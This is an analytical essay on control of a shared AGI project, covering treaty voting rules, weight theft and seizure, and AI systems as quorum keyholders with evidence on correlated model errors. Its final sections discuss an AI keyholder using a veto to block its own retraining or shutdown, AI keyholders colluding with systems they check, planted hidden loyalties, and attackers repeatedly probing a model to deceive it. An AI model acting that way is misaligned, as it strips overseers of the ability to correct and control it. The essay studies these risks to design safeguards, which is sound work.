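| Intelsat's committee at its start in 1964 | The United States and 12.5 points more | The United States | Members with more than 27.4 of the other 39.9 points |
| Intelsat's board from 1973 | Two-thirds of weighted votes, or all but three governors | Nobody | Four governors with more than a third of the votes |
| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen, with no permanent member against | Any of five states | Any seven members |
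| MacAskill's plan, if all equity votes | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States | Any four founders |

Intelsat was set up quickly by diplomatic standards. Congress passed the law that began it in August 1962, the founding states signed the agreement two years later, and the first satellite flew in April 1965. Forethought attributes this speed to the small number of negotiating parties, the American government's urgency to win something in the space race, and the decision to leave the hardest questions for later. The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but the project still fell behind schedule. The agreement aimed for global coverage in late 1967, and the network reached it in 1969. The permanent rules were due by January 1970 and took effect in February 1973. This history contains no evidence that the voting rule caused either delay.

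The Security Council has acted quickly when no permanent member objected. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council demanded that it withdraw. But in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. A veto does most harm when its holder is the one accused, and the AGI plan has the same weakness in a milder form. The United States is the only member that can veto major decisions alone, and it is also the member whose defection MacAskill's safeguards are meant to prevent.

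Intelsat's later history is less encouraging for the allies than it looks. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) set permanent rules that gave each state one vote in the assembly, which decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Votes on the board still depended on use of the satellites, but the United States was capped at 40%. Washington had agreed in 1964 to give up later influence in exchange for early control, because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink.

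MacAskill copies this arrangement. His draft treaty is provisional, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI could widen the American lead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then have less reason to give up influence. The draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Intelsat's first agreement stayed in force until its successor was ready, so a three-year delay prolonged American dominance by three years. The Intelsat agreement also let any member leave on three months' notice. The AGI draft has no clause on leaving and does not settle what would happen to a departing founder's share of the key.

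American participation may still require heavily weighted votes. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, refused to weight its votes, and the United States never joined. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) find every major voting system unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to combine efficient decisions with protection for each member's interests.

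### Delay, theft, seizure and exclusion

MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the drawbacks. A slow project could fall behind its competitors, and an incompetent one could lose control of its AI. To limit the bureaucracy, he would have allies vote on only a few things. But deployment is one of them, so a project that released a new model every month would need six founders' consent twelve times a year. The founders could vote less often by approving a class of models in advance and voting again only when a new model exceeded a set level of ability.

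Involving nine governments and their contractors also gives spies more people and buildings to target. Dividing the key makes the stored weights harder to steal, but a thief who can break into a running system needs only one site. If each of ten data centres had a 1% yearly chance of such a theft, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10% a year. The Five Eyes have long experience of guarding one another's secrets, which is part of MacAskill's reason for choosing them. The other four founders would need to reach the same standard. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a purely American project prepare detailed plans for the theft of its weights and for internal power grabs.

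Seizure by the host is a harder problem. The allies have some leverage outside the data centres because they could withhold chip-making machines, markets and researchers. Non-American states could increase it by forming a coalition before talks with Washington begin, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Their leverage is greatest before the project succeeds, because a Dutch refusal to supply machines would matter much less once the United States had enough chips and an AI that could design factories. MacAskill's safeguards would make a seizure slower and more visible, and might deter a president who was unsure of winning, but they probably could not stop one who controlled the buildings and had a usable copy of the weights.

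Most of the world would have no say, because the nine founding countries contain only about 9% of its population. MacAskill calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any international control. Countries in good standing would receive cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and promises that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the equity. Seats on the governing board go to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to invest to get one.

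Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) offers a bolder defence, arguing that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to reach AGI could become a world government in practice, because its board would make the final decisions about what the AI does. The main danger, it argues, would then be rule by one person. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more. The note also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part.

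Counting orders of magnitude is a poor guide here because it measures the variety of views inside the project, while an excluded country mainly needs protection from the project. A promise to respect Kenya's sovereignty depends on enforcement that the United States can block, and Kenya would hold neither a key nor a switch. The comparison does support the narrower point that sharing control among nine governments is much better than giving it to one leader, even if it is much worse than sharing it with everyone.

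### Many systems or many keys

All these safeguards divide control of one project. A rival view is that having many projects would be better. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging the West's AGI efforts would probably be harmful on balance, though they are very uncertain. A single project would have no rivals to examine its models and no commercial pressure to share its best systems with the rest of society. Checks written into its rules would also be easier to abandon than competition, which companies cannot end by a vote. Davidson and Hadshar ask what, concretely, would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough.

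The case for merging depends largely on whether it would reduce racing. MacAskill values a temporary monopoly because it could let developers pause for a few months when AI is improving fastest. Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would reduce racing within the West, but think regulation could achieve much of the same reduction. China might respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights. A single project would be easier to secure but also a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar list several ways they could be wrong, for instance if only a central project could keep its weights safe.

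The technologist Naam (2026) goes further in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* and argues for spreading AI as widely as possible. He thinks competition between several companies with private models is already much safer than one dominant laboratory, and that models with downloadable weights add more protection. Defenders could use them to secure their own systems, and developers could use one another's AI to check their own. His July essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, puts the burden of proof on those who want a single trusted system, because the dangers of concentrated power are clear from a century of history, while the case for runaway AI rests mainly on thought experiments. A reader objected that diversity is not reassuring, since the world already has many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

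The two sides disagree about whether honest AI systems could contain a dishonest one. Suppose there are nine equally strong systems, each with a single controller who has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one controller is compromised is 37%, and the chance that a majority are is 0.003%. If the honest systems can contain a dishonest one, only the 0.003% risk matters, and having many systems is very safe. The 37% risk matters if one system can do irreparable harm before the others react. On the same assumptions, a shared project with a 6-of-9 rule has a capture risk of about 0.0001%, but whoever captures it faces no rival of similar strength.

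Naam told his interviewers that he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. MacAskill has doubts in the other direction, because slower progress and safer commercial models would weaken the case for a monopoly.

Competing developers could also adopt some of the safeguards of a shared project. Each could require a quorum to copy weights or change a specification, and governments could still jointly approve the largest training runs. Rivals could still inspect one another's models, and each model would be harder for a single person to seize. This arrangement would do less than a shared project to slow a race, because no shared board could make all the developers pause.

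## AI systems as keyholders

Human keyholders go on holiday, skim long documents and work far more slowly than the AI systems whose orders they approve. An AI keyholder would be available at any hour, and it could read all the code and records behind a request and check another system's actions as fast as that system proposes them. OpenAI already lets monitoring models pause a research job without a human order. But an AI keyholder may make the same mistakes as every copy of itself, and whoever runs it may be able to change its judgement quickly.

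### Voting, vetoing and advising

An AI system's approval can count toward the threshold like a person's. The AI can instead hold a veto, so that an order needs its consent as well as the usual human approvals. Or it can only advise, leaving every approval to people. A rule can also combine these roles. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule for changes to computer systems in which a single veto or a set number of rejections stops a change, enough approvals let it through, and any other result leads to further review.

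The roles have very different effects on capture and paralysis. In the 3-of-5 quorum from earlier, each person has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable. Suppose an AI system approves 10% of bad orders, through error or tampering, and refuses 5% of good ones, independently of what the people do.

| Arrangement | Bad orders approved | Good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
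| Three of five people must approve | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| The AI takes one of the five seats | 0.18% | 0.61% |
| Three of five people must approve, and the AI can veto | 0.012% | 5.8% |
| The same, but four people can override the veto | 0.014% | 1.2% |
| The AI only advises, but on one order in ten everyone follows its advice without checking | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Giving the AI a seat changes little. Giving it a veto cuts the risk of capture tenfold, but its wrong refusals then block more good orders than all the human absences do. The rate at which it wrongly refuses could also be far above 5%. In Zhu and colleagues' two-of-three test, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on fewer than 1% of valid approvals. Letting four people override the veto would prevent most of the blocking of good orders while keeping nearly all of the protection against capture.

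In this example, the most bad orders get through when the AI advises, although that seems the safest role because the AI has no vote. One piece of bad advice reaches all five people at once, so no threshold can stop it. People can avoid this by writing down their own views before they read the AI's.

### Why nine copies are not nine keyholders

An organisation could fill a quorum cheaply by running one model nine times. How much the extra copies add depends on the correlation between their votes, ρ, which is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, correlation multiplies the variance of the vote count by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent votes whose average would be equally steady:

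effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine copies with ρ = 0.6 therefore count as 9/5.8, or about 1.6 votes. Running a thousand copies would add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.67 here. An ordinary count would still give the nine copies nine votes, which could outweigh several independent keyholders.

Real copies are probably even more alike. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When they ran the same model again with some randomness in its output, the median correlation between the runs was 1.00. A majority vote among three runs was barely better than a single run.

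The formula gives the variance of an average, not the chance that a quorum approves a bad order. Suppose each of nine copies approves 5% of bad orders, and ρ is 0.6 because all nine give a single shared response in 60% of cases and respond independently in the rest. A 5-of-9 majority then approves 3% of bad orders, compared with about 0.003% if the copies were always independent.

The formula also does not cover deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for inputs on which the copies fail together, and a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other eight. Nine copies therefore give little more protection against an attacker than a single keyholder would, even if their average correlation on ordinary requests is low.

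### Different models, similar mistakes

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program ran on a million test cases and succeeded on more than 99% of them. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the observed rates would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

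Several programmers made the same errors, such as misunderstanding a point of geometry, and these errors did not come from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and they caution that their result comes from one small application.

Language models also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. Random errors would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models shared many errors even when their developers and designs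 differed.

More capable models may therefore be less independent keyholders. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more among the more capable models.

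Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. An AI keyholder might likewise be too lenient with a plan from an AI system that reasons as it does.

Three studies measured the loss of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates.

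| Voters | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Thirty answers from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.65 |

Unanimity among AI voters is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide four to six effective votes, roughly twice as many as the models. This only weakly suggests that mixed quorums of people and models would do better than models alone, because the estimate treats the people as interchangeable and the tasks were ordinary reading exercises.

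Errors were most independent in the table's mixed group of leading and small models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority of all eleven models was right less often than a majority of the three leading models. Choosing a keyholder because its errors are independent may therefore mean accepting a less accurate one.

Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to avoid shared errors either. Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that shared training ancestry did not predict shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model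 scored 91%.

### What shared errors do to the threshold

Shared errors do the most damage to strict rules, which exist to keep bad orders out. Li and Hai found a correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. They measured it in an underlying score. The models' yes-or-no votes are less correlated, so the figure does not fit the formula for effective votes, but Li and Hai's statistical model can be used to calculate its effect on a threshold. If each of five models approves a quarter of bad orders, a 5-of-5 rule lets through 0.1% of them when the errors are independent and about 5% at this correlation.

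When Li and Hai chose thresholds for real groups of models, allowing for correlation changed the best threshold in 41% of cases. But about four-fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting came from weighing how serious each of the two kinds of error is, which doesn't require measuring correlation.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes AI voters that break the rules from those that follow every rule but still approve something harmful. Suppose that at most f of n voters are corrupt, at most e others mistakenly approve the same bad order, and at most u others fail to support a good one. The number of approvals required, k, must then be greater than f + e, the most a bad order can collect, and no greater than n − f − u, the fewest a good order can receive.

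With nine voters, of which one is corrupt, three could make the same mistake and two may fail to respond, the threshold can be five or six. If five could make the same mistake, the threshold would have to be at least seven, but a good order could count on only six approvals. No threshold would then prevent both capture and paralysis, and the only remedy would be to find voters that make different mistakes.

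### Can groups of AI agents agree?

Voters that each judge well may still fail to reach a decision together. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4 to 16 agents the easy task of agreeing on one of the whole numbers that members had started with. No agent had reason to prefer one number to another. Even without a saboteur, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67% of its runs and the smaller in 16%. Warning the larger model that saboteurs might be present made it do worse even when there were none.

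When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, the saboteurs usually kept the group from agreeing before time ran out, but seldom led it to settle on a bad value. Other designs are easier to mislead. Berdoz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic in which a single deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models.

A fixed program can help honest agents agree despite saboteurs. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) set 15 honest agents a similar task and added two saboteurs. In one setting, the honest agents agreed in only one run out of ten without the program, but in all ten when it discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent chose its next number. The saboteurs always pushed toward the extremes, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler one could pass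 the filter by proposing plausible values.

Those experiments used small models, but stronger ones can stall too. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 arrange a group meeting while one member kept making excuses. The agents booked the meeting in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the models, the group size and how they exchanged messages. A main reason for the failures was that nobody had specified how many participants were enough to go ahead.

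A k-of-n rule supplies that number. AI keyholders also avoid most of the negotiation, because each one only approves or refuses a fixed text and a program counts the answers. The difficulties return if the keyholders have to draft an order together.

Discussion before a vote can also remove the protection of a high threshold. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives an example of five independent voters, each wrong 30% of the time. If they vote without discussion, all five are wrong in 0.24% of cases. If they average their views before voting, they always agree, and all five are wrong in 16.3% of cases. The 5-of-5 rule then works like a 3-of-5 rule, even though the record contains five approvals.

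### Who controls the AI's vote

An AI keyholder's signature comes from a computer, and whoever administers that computer may be able to sign without running the model. A developer can also change the model's vote by retraining it, and an operator can do so by rewriting its standing instructions, swapping in another version, or choosing which documents it sees. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) warns that agents may look independent even when they share a provider or controller.

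These powers resemble the power to dismiss and replace a human keyholder, but they are easier to use quietly, because a dismissed official can protest or talk to a journalist, while an altered instruction may leave no trace outside the operator's records. If one company holds a seat on a 3-of-5 quorum and also runs the AI in another seat, it controls two votes, as it would if two human members worked for it.

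An AI keyholder therefore needs more than its own key to be separate. Its developer should not be the company whose models the quorum directs, because anyone able to plant a hidden loyalty in those models could plant the same loyalty in the keyholder. A different brand name does not prove that a keyholder is separate. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although they knew of no public link between the two. Designers should measure shared errors by giving all the keyholders the same faulty test orders.

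The operator should be independent too. A court or an auditor could run the model on a protected machine that releases the signing key only to the approved program. Nobody who proposes orders should have an administrator's account on that machine.

Separate data matters at least as much as separate models. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) calculate the fewest faults, counted at their source, that could reach enough voters to approve an order. If three voters in a 3-of-5 quorum rely on the same log, that number is one, even if the three are different models. He and Yu prove that adding voters while keeping the threshold the same can never raise this number. Their evidence is mathematics and simulation. The practical remedy is to give keyholders different data. For example, one could read network traffic while another reads the machines' own records.

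The keyholder should be a fixed version that outsiders have inspected. A fingerprint of its weights and instructions would show whether anyone had altered it. But attackers can practise on a model that never changes. If each new wording of a bad request has a 1% chance of deceiving it, an attacker with a private copy has a 95% chance of finding one that works within 300 attempts. The weights should therefore stay secret, and the operator should limit and record repeated requests.

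### Should an AI be able to block human orders?

The best argument for a veto is that an AI system could refuse unlawful orders, as the soldiers and officials whom AI has replaced could have done. It has no family to threaten, and nobody can bribe it with a comfortable retirement. A veto can only block actions, so someone who captured only the AI keyholder could obstruct the quorum but not issue orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reviewers of dangerous actions need a practical ability to refuse, which an adviser does not have.

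However, a veto could prevent people from correcting the AI. A model that misinterpreted the law, or had aims its developers had not noticed, could block its own retraining or shutdown. AI keyholders might also collude with one another or with the systems they are meant to check, and measuring correlations between their honest errors would not reveal this. A veto also allows whoever secretly controls the AI to block decisions alone. In an international project, the country that supplied the model might gain a veto that the treaty did not grant it.

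These objections are more serious for some orders than for others. The veto is easiest to defend for acts that are rare and hard to reverse, such as copying the weights or removing safeguards, because a wrong refusal usually only causes a delay. It should not cover orders to stop a system, because blocking one could let harm continue.

It is harder to decide whether the AI keyholder should be able to veto orders to retrain or replace it. If it can, people may be unable to correct it. If it can't, three corrupt members of a 3-of-5 quorum could replace it with a compliant model and then approve whatever they liked. Requiring four of the five people to approve a replacement, the same number needed to override a veto, would prevent three members from doing this and still leave people with the final decision.
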